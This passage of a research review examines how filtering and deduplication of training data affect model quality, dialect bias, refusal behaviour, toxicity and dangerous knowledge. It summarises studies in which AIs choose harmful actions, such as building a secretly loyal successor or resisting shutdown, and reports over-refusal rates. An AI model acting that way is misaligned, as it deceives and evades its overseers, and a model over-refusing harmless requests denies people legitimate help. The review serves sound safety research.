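In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. They compared the average scores each filter gave to web pages that a classifier had labeled as African American Language or as the mainstream English of White Americans. Thirteen of the 16 filters scored African American Language lower on average. The total of 16 counts QuRating four times because it rates four qualities separately.

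| Filters | How they represent text | Which variety scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| English detector; toxicity classifier | fastText | Mainstream English, for both |
| Two classifiers with Wikipedia as the reference | fastText | African American Language, for both |
| Five classifiers with other or mixed references | fastText | Mainstream English, for at least 11 of these 12 |
| Wikipedia perplexity filter | Counts of word sequences | ″ |
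| FineWeb-Edu | Document embeddings | ″ |
| AskLLM; QuRating (four ratings) | A language model's judgment | ″ |

FineWeb-Edu is the only one of these filters that uses embeddings of whole documents, so the overall count is weak evidence about that design. Training on Wikipedia doesn't explain the exceptions, because three other filters were also trained partly or entirely on it, and at least two of them favored mainstream English.

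A more serious problem is that many of the pages may not have contained African American Language. The team used pages that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to contain it. Speakers of African American Language checked texts from another dataset, C4, and found features of the language in only 31% of those the classifier rated between 80% and 90%, and in 23% of those it rated higher. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. A quality filter should remove such lists, so the finding that 13 of 16 filters disfavor African American Language may partly reflect mislabeled spam.

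The same weakness affects the team's counts for whole datasets. The classifier labeled about 0.03% of documents in a FineWeb sample as African American Language, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth of the share. Some of that drop, too, probably comes from removing spam.

Deas and colleagues also scored texts from known sources, which avoids the labeling problem. Most of the filters rated transcripts of natural conversation higher than song lyrics and tweets. But this test had no matching texts in mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters disadvantage African American Language.

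### How narrow the remaining topics are

*CuraWeb*, from Meituan, compares the topics of several datasets by sorting 50 million documents from each into the same 26 categories. The three largest categories made up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu but only 26.5% of CuraWeb. The table's last column converts each dataset's entropy H into 2^H, the number of equally common topics that would give the same entropy.

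| Dataset | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of equal topics |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.442 | 21.7 |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.380 | 20.8 |
| DCLM | 4.308 | 19.8 |
| CuraWeb | 4.295 | 19.6 |
| Dolma 3 | 4.086 | 17.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.733 | 13.3 |

A drop in entropy this large means that the mix of topics changed, although entropy can miss harmful deletions, as CuraWeb's own deduplication step showed. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu has more about teaching, history, culture and politics than FineWeb, and less about business, law, entertainment and travel.

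Filtering also changed which words appear near religious terms. In FineWeb, "christian" and "jewish" often appear with words from dating websites, such as "singles", but these associations are weaker in FineWeb-Edu. This could well be an improvement, since dating adverts contain little information about religion.

Selective filtering doesn't always narrow the topics this much. DCLM, the dataset from the DataComp-LM project, also relies on a single quality classifier, but its topics are about as varied as CuraWeb's. FineWeb-Edu's narrowness probably results more from its definition of quality than from filtering itself. But the 26 categories are broad, so a dataset could cover all of them and still lose most of the viewpoints within each.

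### Do the benchmark gains justify the losses?

The main argument for selective filters is that they produce more capable models. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. Changing only the data produced large gains. Scores rose from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

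Nait Saada and colleagues confirm the general effect. With four of their five reference sets, stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on the easier ARC questions. With the fifth, a collection of mathematical web pages, the strictest filter lowered accuracy, probably because the pages it selected were too specialized. Training on filtered web pages could even work better than training on the reference documents themselves. However, they always kept enough text to avoid repetition, so their results don't account for developers running out of fresh text sooner when they filter strictly.

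They also tested whether the scores measure quality in a broader sense. If the scores did, training on high-scoring text should make a model better even at predicting low-scoring text, because cleaner text is easier to learn from. That didn't happen, and they concluded that the scores mostly reflect similarity of style or subject.

The CuraWeb comparison is less favorable to FineWeb-Edu. Meituan trained models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens from each dataset and averaged their scores on ten tests.

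| Dataset | Meituan's quality score | MMLU | OpenBookQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuraWeb | 0.521 | 47.16 | 43.90 | 48.07 |
| DCLM | 0.448 | 39.15 | 41.80 | 46.25 |
| Nemotron-CC | 0.392 | 36.25 | 40.30 | 45.73 |
| Dolma 3 | 0.457 | 40.56 | 40.60 | 45.30 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.610 | 28.02 | 44.20 | 44.26 |

FineWeb-Edu had the highest quality score but the lowest average benchmark score. It came first on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, but on MMLU it scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Penedo and colleagues got 37% on MMLU with a smaller model, so differences in training or in how the teams ran the test probably contributed to the gap. Meituan was also comparing its own dataset with competitors.

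These results suggest that filtering by a single narrow definition of quality can reduce a model's general ability. They aren't evidence against all selective filtering, since CuraWeb itself removes pages with low scores for knowledge and reasoning and repeats the best ones.

Benchmarks also can't measure every loss. MMLU and ARC consist of exam questions, which are much more like the text FineWeb-Edu keeps than the text it drops. As a better check, Penedo and colleagues used perplexity (lower is better) to measure how well models trained on each dataset predicted text from many sources.

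| Text | Perplexity, FineWeb | Perplexity, FineWeb-Edu | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 | +133% |
| Tweets in White-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 | +95% |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 | +25% |
| An incel forum | 18.3 | 20.8 | +14% |
| Wikipedia on philosophy and thinking | 14.1 | 16.1 | +14% |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 | −22% |
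| Scientific papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 | −28% |

The FineWeb-Edu models were better at predicting scientific and mathematical writing and worse at predicting every kind of informal writing, including posts from misogynist forums, which many developers would want to remove. Predictions worsened most for African American English. Its perplexity was already 2.5 times that of White-aligned English, and filtering raised the ratio to 3.0.

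## Deduplicating instruction and safety data

Developers also deduplicate fine-tuning examples, where a false match can do more harm than in web text. Deleting one web page about eviction law leaves many others, but a safety dataset may hold only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and some of them show the model where a boundary lies. Contrast pairs do this most directly. For example, a model should answer "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a program, and refuse "How do I kill a person?" Deduplication that compares only the questions could treat the two as copies and delete one.

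None of the refusal studies below trained the same model with and without semantic deduplication, so what they imply about it is an inference.

### How many refusals a model needs

A model that has already learned to refuse may need very few examples to keep doing so. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 chat model on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, and the share of malicious requests it fulfilled rose from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then trained the damaged model on a single example, a request to bypass security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal, and the share fell to zero. The same treatment brought a Qwen2.5 model down from 98.8% to 10.0%, slightly below its original rate. An algorithm picked the example from 256 candidates, so a random one might work less well.

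A model without earlier safety training needs more examples to learn refusals, but still not many. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a varying number of safety examples. Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to roughly 58% of attack prompts. That rate fell to roughly 27% with 150 random safety examples and 7% with 1,000. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 selected examples made reasoning models about as safe as the full set of 40,000 did.

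Extra refusals in the training data can also make a model worse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on different numbers of bare refusals, then tested it on harmful requests from AdvBench and on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Bare refusals in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3% | 48% |
| 512 | 0% | 32% |
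| 1,024 | 1% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 1% | 16% |

After the first few hundred refusals, adding more made the model almost no safer on this test and much less useful. But when the training answers explained the problem instead of just refusing, the model answered 71% to 75% of the lookalikes with up to 1,024 examples, and still answered only 2% to 3% of the AdvBench requests.

Refusals are also unusually repetitive. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes them as formulaic, often consisting of a fixed apology and a statement of inability that barely depend on the request. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), training once on a safety corpus of 219 million tokens late in pretraining produced most of the effect on refusals that came from repeating the corpus to fill 500 million tokens. Removing some near-identical refusals would therefore probably do little damage and might help.

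The same study also found leaked test questions. Of 1,000 test prompts from the BeaverTails safety dataset, 196 overlapped with the safety corpus, and 185 of those were exact matches.

### Why harmless lookalikes matter more

The harmless side of a contrast pair is harder to replace. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. As training went on, the models refused more harmful requests but also more harmless lookalikes. Lu, Xu and colleagues then estimated how much training on one prompt would change a model's response to another. The effect was particularly strong between harmful prompts and their lookalikes, so learning to refuse a violent request also makes a model more likely to refuse a harmless question that resembles it.

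*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that after safety training, models refuse harmless requests most often when they closely resemble harmful training requests. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove only the harm. For example, a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open it and retrieve documents legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 4% of these rewrites before safety training. After training that gave harmless examples 80% of the weight, it refused 71% of them and 45% of looser rewrites that kept only the general idea.

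The team then compared two sets of harmless training data, each combined with the same harmful requests and refusals. One was Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions and answers. The other had 248 examples built from the rewrites. The table shows results for Llama 3.

| Test | Before safety training | 22,000 generic examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests refused* | | | |
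| Koala (everyday requests) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| OR-Bench, hard lookalikes | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| *Harmful requests answered* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples did far better on harmless requests, although there were nearly 90 times fewer of them, but they led to a few more harmful answers and didn't solve the problem. Xue and colleagues write that refusals fell below their original level, but none of the figures above are below that level. They also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misjudge partial answers.

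In their last comparison, using looser rewrites as the harmless training data raised refusals on Koala from 21% to between 55% and 60%. Deduplicating a whole safety dataset would tend to delete the closest rewrites first, because they most resemble the harmful requests. The remaining harmless data would be more like the looser rewrites, which worked much less well.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, found a similar benefit from contrast pairs about politics. They wanted a model to refuse requests for manipulative propaganda but still answer ordinary political questions. They added 4,986 harmless prompts, each written as the counterpart of a harmful one, to a training set of 32,405 refusals. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and refusals of harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.

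Adding lookalikes doesn't always work. When Lu and colleagues added 250 lookalikes from XSTest to their training data, Qwen2.5-7B answered 53% of the OR-Bench lookalikes, up from 34%, but Llama 3 8B stayed at 59%, and both models did slightly worse on another test, OKTest. The XSTest prompts may have helped less because they were not counterparts of the harmful requests in the training set.

### Which fields the software compares

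Unlike a web page, a fine-tuning example has several parts, so the developer must decide which ones to embed. Some pipelines compare only instructions. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) ranks examples by usefulness, then skips any whose instruction is too similar to one already chosen. *Infinity Instruct* (2025) also embeds only instructions, with a stated threshold of 0.3. That would be extremely loose for a cosine similarity, so it may be a distance.

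Other pipelines compare complete dialogues. In an early example, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta clustered the dialogues, sorted each cluster by quality and difficulty, and kept a dialogue only if it wasn't too similar to any ranked above it.

Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing fine-tuning data. In both its exact-matching and embedding steps, it chooses which fields to compare based on the type of example. Exact matching combines the instruction with the answer, and adds the preferred and rejected answers for preference data. The configuration shown in the paper uses an embedding similarity threshold of 0.92.

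CuratorKIT can save its embeddings between runs, so that it can reject new examples that duplicate ones it accepted earlier. This could break up contrast pairs. Developers may write harmless counterparts to harmful prompts only after they notice that a model refuses too much, and CuratorKIT could then reject them as duplicates of the harmful prompts already in its index. It writes every rejected example to a file with the reason, so a developer could find the mistake.

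Leaving a field out of the embedded text can make different examples look identical. *mR3* (2025) embedded multiple-choice questions together with their answer options, because many questions contained little more than "which of the following is correct". In safety data, the important difference between examples is whether the model should help, and that difference is often in the answer.

### A contrast pair under four settings

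This invented dataset has three examples:

- **A:** "How do I kill a Python process?", with instructions for stopping the program.
- **B:** "How do I kill a person?", with a standard refusal.
- **C:** "How do I forge a prescription?", with the same refusal.

Suppose the software embeds the prompt and the answer separately, then joins the two lists of numbers and gives the prompt a share w of the weight. The similarity of two examples is then

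w × (similarity of prompts) + (1 − w) × (similarity of answers)

Suppose examples A and B have a prompt similarity of 0.86 and an answer similarity of 0.10. B and C have a prompt similarity of 0.40 and identical answers. A and C are too different to match under any setting here. The last row adds the same long system prompt to all three examples, and this prompt makes up three-quarters of the embedding.

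| What the software embeds | A and B | B and C | Deleted at 0.85 | Deleted at 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.86 | 0.40 | A or B | nothing |
| Prompt and answer, equal weight | 0.48 | 0.70 | nothing | nothing |
| Prompt and answer, 10% on the prompt | 0.18 | 0.94 | B or C | B or C |
| Whole dialogue with shared system prompt | 0.87 | 0.93 | one or two of the three | B or C |

If the software embeds only the prompts and uses a threshold of 0.85, it deletes one example from the contrast pair. If it deletes A, the only remaining question that starts with "How do I kill" is answered with a refusal, and the model has no example showing that the word can be harmless. If it deletes B, that wording appears only with a helpful answer. The studies above suggest that losing A is usually worse, because other refusals can teach a model to refuse violent requests, while matched harmless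 examples are scarce.

SemDeDup usually keeps the item that is less typical of its cluster. It would therefore probably keep the Python question if both items were in a cluster of violent requests, and the violent request if they were in a cluster of programming questions.

Embedding the answer helps keep deduplication from treating the contrast pair as duplicates, but when the answer dominates the embedding, refusals to unrelated requests look like copies of each other. The software could reduce hundreds of refusals about forgery, poisons and stalking to a handful, so the model would see few of the situations that call for refusal. A long shared system prompt makes both kinds of false match more likely because it makes all the examples look more alike.

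Real embedding models might well place the Python question farther from the violent one than this example assumes, because the subjects are so different. The filing-cabinet pair is at greater risk because both versions mention the same cabinet, documents and office. Embedding models' errors with negation and opposing arguments suggest that they often miss differences like the one between stealing documents and retrieving them legally.

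Matching by wording, as MinHash does, can also delete prompts that share a template but differ in meaning. For this reason, *Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a dataset for training image generators, chose embeddings with a threshold of 0.8. With a Jaccard threshold near 0.8, though, MinHash would almost always keep both "kill" questions, because their Jaccard index, based on three-word runs, is only 0.5.

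### Varied selection against random selection

Pham and colleagues came closest to testing deduplication when they compared varied safety examples with random ones. They chose examples from a pool of 2,483 in several ways and measured how often the resulting models gave unsafe answers to attack prompts.

| Safety examples | Random | Spread evenly over harm categories | Spread evenly, refusals of harmful requests only | Most typical of each category |
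|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% | 23.9% |
| 350 | 10.5% | 10.7% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Spreading the examples over harm categories helped somewhat with 150 examples but hardly at all with 350. Choosing only clear refusals of harmful requests helped a little more. For the last column, the team used embeddings to select the examples closest to the center of each category. This worked well for small sets but was worse than random selection for larger ones, perhaps because typical examples resemble each other and so add less new information. Each figure in that column comes from a single selection, so the reversal could be due to chance.

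These results support keeping a variety of harms in a small dataset. They don't show that semantic deduplication would preserve that variety, because a language model assigned the harm categories. An embedding model might separate the same harms poorly, and deduplication might then remove many examples of some of them. The team also found that models refused more harmless questions as the number of safety examples grew, with all four selection methods it tried. A smaller set can therefore be better for both safety and usefulness than a larger, carelessly chosen one.

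A small set of general instruction data selected using embeddings can train a model as well as the full set. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) used embeddings to select 3.5% of 2 million examples. A 16-billion-parameter model trained on that selection scored 0.71% higher on average across four benchmarks than one trained on all the examples. A change in refusals could easily fail to show up in that average.

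*Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?* (2026) gives more reason for caution. It compared two ways of removing duplicate prompts, embedding similarity and SimHash, which gives similar short codes to texts with similar wording.

| | SimHash | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts discarded | 6.8% | 14.7% |
| Near-duplicates remaining | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Loss from rare domains | 3.9% | 11.6% |
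| Over-pruning | 5.6% | 14.8% |

The embedding method discarded more than twice as many prompts, so it likely lost more distinct ones. It also left more near-duplicates behind. A stricter similarity threshold would discard fewer prompts but leave even more near-duplicates. In record-linkage terms, the method made more false matches and missed more true ones. The comparison covers one collection and one setting of each method, and a better embedding model could change the result.

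Developers can also define redundancy so that deduplication keeps contrast pairs. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognize harmful prompts and answers in Southeast Asian languages. In synthetic safety data, harmless examples are often questions and harmful ones are often commands, so a model could learn to classify by grammar instead of meaning. The team therefore trained a simple classifier based only on which words a text contains, and removed the examples it could label confidently. This cut the data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language, and a model trained on the reduced set performed about as well as one trained on the full set.

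That filter should tend to keep contrast pairs, because two texts with nearly the same words but different labels are hard for a word-based classifier to tell apart. Semantic deduplication of prompts tends to remove one member of such pairs. But the experiment measured how well the models detect harm, not whether a chatbot trained on such data would refuse the right requests.

### Preference data and repeated votes

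A preference dataset records which of two answers a person preferred. Developers often use it to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Repeated records can be separate votes on the same two answers, so deleting them changes the vote count used in training.

In the usual design, if answer A scores d points more than answer B, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

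1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If n_A people chose A and n_B chose B, the best-fitting difference is d = ln(n_A / n_B).

Suppose 100 people compare two answers about assisted dying. Seventy prefer the one that stresses personal choice, and 30 prefer the one that stresses protecting vulnerable people.

| Deduplication | Votes left | Predicted support for the first answer | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 to 30 | 70% | 0.85 |
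| Exact, comparing the prompt and both answers in order | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Semantic, comparing the prompt only | 1 to 0, or 0 to 1 | close to 100% or 0% | no finite value |

When people vote between two answers to the same prompt, exact deduplication turns a clear majority into a tie by keeping one record for each side. CuratorKIT's exact matching would do this if each vote were stored as a separate record, since it compares the prompt and both answers. Deduplicating by prompt keeps only one vote. If 30% of the votes were for the minority view and the software picks one at random, there is a 30% chance that only the minority view remains. Embedding all the text might not help, because records of opposing votes contain the same answers with the labels swapped and could have nearly identical embeddings.

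The effect is small if each comparison has only one vote, although semantic deduplication could still merge votes on similar questions. Developers can avoid the problem by recording the number of votes for each answer before removing duplicates.

The original count can also misrepresent opinion, because one person may have voted many times or a language model may have generated thousands of near-identical judgments. Removing repeats corrects the count in those cases, but a developer can identify them only if the dataset records who or what cast each vote.

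## From altered training data to altered model values

A claim that deduplication or filtering changes a model's values depends on a chain with three links:

1. The procedure changes the share of some value-relevant content, such as hate speech or stories about AI systems that deceive people.
2. The new share changes the base model, which is the model as it stands after pretraining.
3. The change survives post-training.

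There is good evidence that these procedures can change the mix of content. For example, CuraWeb's semantic deduplication cut the share of science and mathematics pages from 25% to 19%. But no published study appears to have counted safety-relevant text before and after deduplication, so even the first step, a change in the training data, is uncertain for the content that matters most here.

Researchers have studied the second and third links by adding or removing one kind of content, then testing the resulting models. None of the seven studies in this section varied deduplication. Several used already deduplicated text for every model, so they can't show its effect. The studies measured toxic language, compliance with harmful requests, dangerous knowledge, and choices in scenarios about AI systems, but not political opinions or cultural attitudes. The closest test of semantic deduplication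 itself is the *FairDeDup* comparison, which found larger gender gaps but concerned image models.

### Stories about AI systems

The web contains many accounts of AI systems that lie or resist shutdown, from science fiction to research papers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether training on such accounts makes a model behave the same way. It compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Each version trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text.

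- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text.
- **Filtered:** the same text without documents that matched a list of terms for AI and for sinister non-human minds, such as HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and the team filled the gap with repeats of other documents.
- **Misalignment added:** the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents in which an AI chooses a harmful action. These made up about 1% of the tokens.
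- **Alignment added:** the unfiltered text plus the same amount of machine-written text in which the AI chooses the right action.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of questions for which the model picks the harmful action. The team wrote 2,671 questions from articles and similar sources, and generated the added documents from the same scenarios. It wrote the other 1,503 from textbooks and generated no documents for them, to see whether any effect would carry over to these questions.

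All four versions then went through the same post-training. This consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows misalignment rates when the prompt described the model as an AI.

| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
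|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Misalignment added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Alignment added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |

Adding good examples reduced misalignment much more than filtering did. On the article questions, removing about 9% of the data lowered the base model's misalignment rate by 14 percentage points, while adding about 1% lowered it by more than 35. After post-training, about 70% of the reduction from filtering and 80% of the reduction from adding examples remained. Prompting the models to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered all four rates, but the unfiltered model still chose the harmful action 33.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the model trained with the added examples.

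Tice and colleagues suggest a reason. Their added documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and then rejects it, which gives the model examples of the right choice in difficult situations. The filtered model has seen almost nothing about how an AI behaves in such situations. Contrast pairs in fine-tuning data work in a similar way. The filter also removed neutral and favorable discussion of AI, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers removed only the accounts of misbehavior.

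The model with misalignment added had the highest misalignment rate before post-training but the second lowest afterwards. The team thinks early exposure to bad behavior may have made that behavior easier to correct in post-training. Timing also seems to matter. When the same kind of documents appeared only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end, the rates after post-training were 46.8% and 47.5%, both higher than the unfiltered model's 41.0%.

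### How far to trust the misalignment rates

A model that answered at random would score 50% on this test, so the unfiltered base model's 44.7% isn't clear evidence of a preference for misaligned actions. That model also had the strongest tendency to favor one answer position. The team asked each question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50%. Part of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models could therefore come from how they handle multiple-choice questions. Such differences can't explain the very low rates with alignment documents added, or the 73.5% rate of the base model trained on misalignment documents at the end of training.

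The effect of the added documents also seems fairly narrow. The documents covered the same kinds of scenarios as the test, even for the textbook questions. Adding fiction with friendly AI characters instead, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, helped much less. On a standard personality test, the models barely differed in traits such as openness and agreeableness. They differed more in traits such as psychopathy, but post-training removed most of those differences.

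Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, too many for the team to repeat the runs. The models with added alignment documents also scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven ability tests. Other training can produce similarly low misalignment rates. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which did not train on these documents, had a rate of 13.6% on the article questions with the same prompt. But Olmo 3 had much more training overall, so the comparison doesn't show that the team's models could have reached a low rate without the documents.

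### Removing toxic text

Studies of toxic text also suggest that filtering can have mixed effects. In an early large experiment, reported in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 with toxic pages removed. They scored toxicity from 0 to 1 with the Perspective classifier. The table shows how stricter filtering affected the models' average performance at answering questions, most of them unrelated to toxicity.

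| Pages removed | Data left | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Below 0.06 (the least toxic pages) | 92% | +1.7% |

Models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text. They were also the worst at recognizing toxic text, even after fine-tuning for that task. The models best at recognizing it were trained on the version in the last row, from which the least toxic pages had been removed.

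Filters for other properties can affect toxicity too. A quality filter made the models produce more toxic text, though it wasn't meant to select for toxicity. Quality and toxicity scores were poorly aligned in these datasets, partly because books scored high on both. In a separate experiment on the Pile dataset, removing Wikipedia, about 2% of the data, raised the toxicity of the models' output by 4.2%. This effect is small and probably comes from a single run, but it shows why developers can't assume that a procedure unrelated to values won't change a model's behavior.

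Longpre and colleagues did not give their models safety training, so they tested only the second link. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) also tested the third in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The table compares toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for prompts from ToxiGen, a test about demographic groups.

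| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the model trained without them, but after every treatment it was less toxic. The advantage was only two or three points with prompting or fine-tuning, but large with DPO and steering. Strong steering, unlike weak steering, made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The benefit of steering was greatest when 4chan posts made up 10% of the training data, and it shrank at higher percentages.

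Removing 4chan posts made the base model safer but the final model less safe, so testing only the base model would have been misleading. The documents about misaligned AI also had opposite effects on the base and final models.

### Why toxic examples might help

Li and colleagues explain their results by how a model represents ideas internally. Researchers often find that a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. The team measures the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as

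E = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the concept's direction, vⱼ is the direction of any other concept, and both have length 1. E is therefore the concept's highest cosine similarity to any other concept, ignoring the sign.

Suppose the direction for toxicity has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the direction for informal language. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from informal language, which makes its writing stiffer. If the similarity is only 0.3, developers can push it much further from toxicity before its writing becomes equally stiff. The theory is that a concept's direction becomes more separate from others when the training data contains more examples of that concept.

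The team tested this in a tiny artificial model with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as they became more common. The evidence from real language models is less direct. Simple classifiers that detected toxicity from parts of the model's activations were about one percentage point more accurate on average when the training data contained 25% 4chan posts than when it contained none, and more of those parts gave high accuracy. This shows that the model represented toxicity more clearly, but not that reduced entanglement caused the better results after DPO or steering.

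### Training on only the safest text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing an embedding-based filter in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), using the higher of two ratings, one from a language model and one from a classifier built on a text embedding model. They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of the text.

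All the models learned to refuse harmful requests during post-training, and almost no attacks succeeded at that point. The team then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety but often weakens it. The table shows the attack success rate after this fine-tuning, or the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
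| All the text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Text rated 0, plus rewritten versions of text rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on text rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such content is harmful | 20.0% |

Removing everything but the safest text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful content doesn't learn how to respond to it. Their rewritten texts kept the sensitive subjects but put them in context. For example, a caption for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.

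The five-point rise is weak evidence by itself, because it comes from one comparison and the filter also reduced the variety of the text. The total fall from 43.8% to 20.0% is more convincing, and it is consistent with Tice and colleagues' finding that adding good examples has a larger effect than removing bad ones.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering works much better when developers want to keep a model from learning particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude knowledge related to biological weapons from models with 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged any training document containing at least two of those terms. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. A weaker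 version used a second classifier in midtraining to keep flagged documents that were harmless, and removed only 5.0% there.

The filtered models scored about as low as random guessing on one version of a test of the filtered-out knowledge, and they performed as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtering held up for as many as 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred. The models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering wouldn't protect a model that can search the web.

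Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For example, their method might remove only a passage about *E. coli* and salmonella from an article about indoor farming. The classifier that selects tokens for removal applies a linear formula to a small language model's embedding of each token. It resembles the FineWeb-Edu classifier but works on a much finer scale.

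An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, it needed about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is a good sign for larger models, though the biggest commercial ones are far larger than those tested.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether filtered models could learn to refuse medical questions while answering others. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and seldom refused ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So removing whole documents can make a model's behavior harder to control, even when the aim is to remove knowledge. Most deduplication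 also removes whole documents.

### Why knowledge and behavior differ

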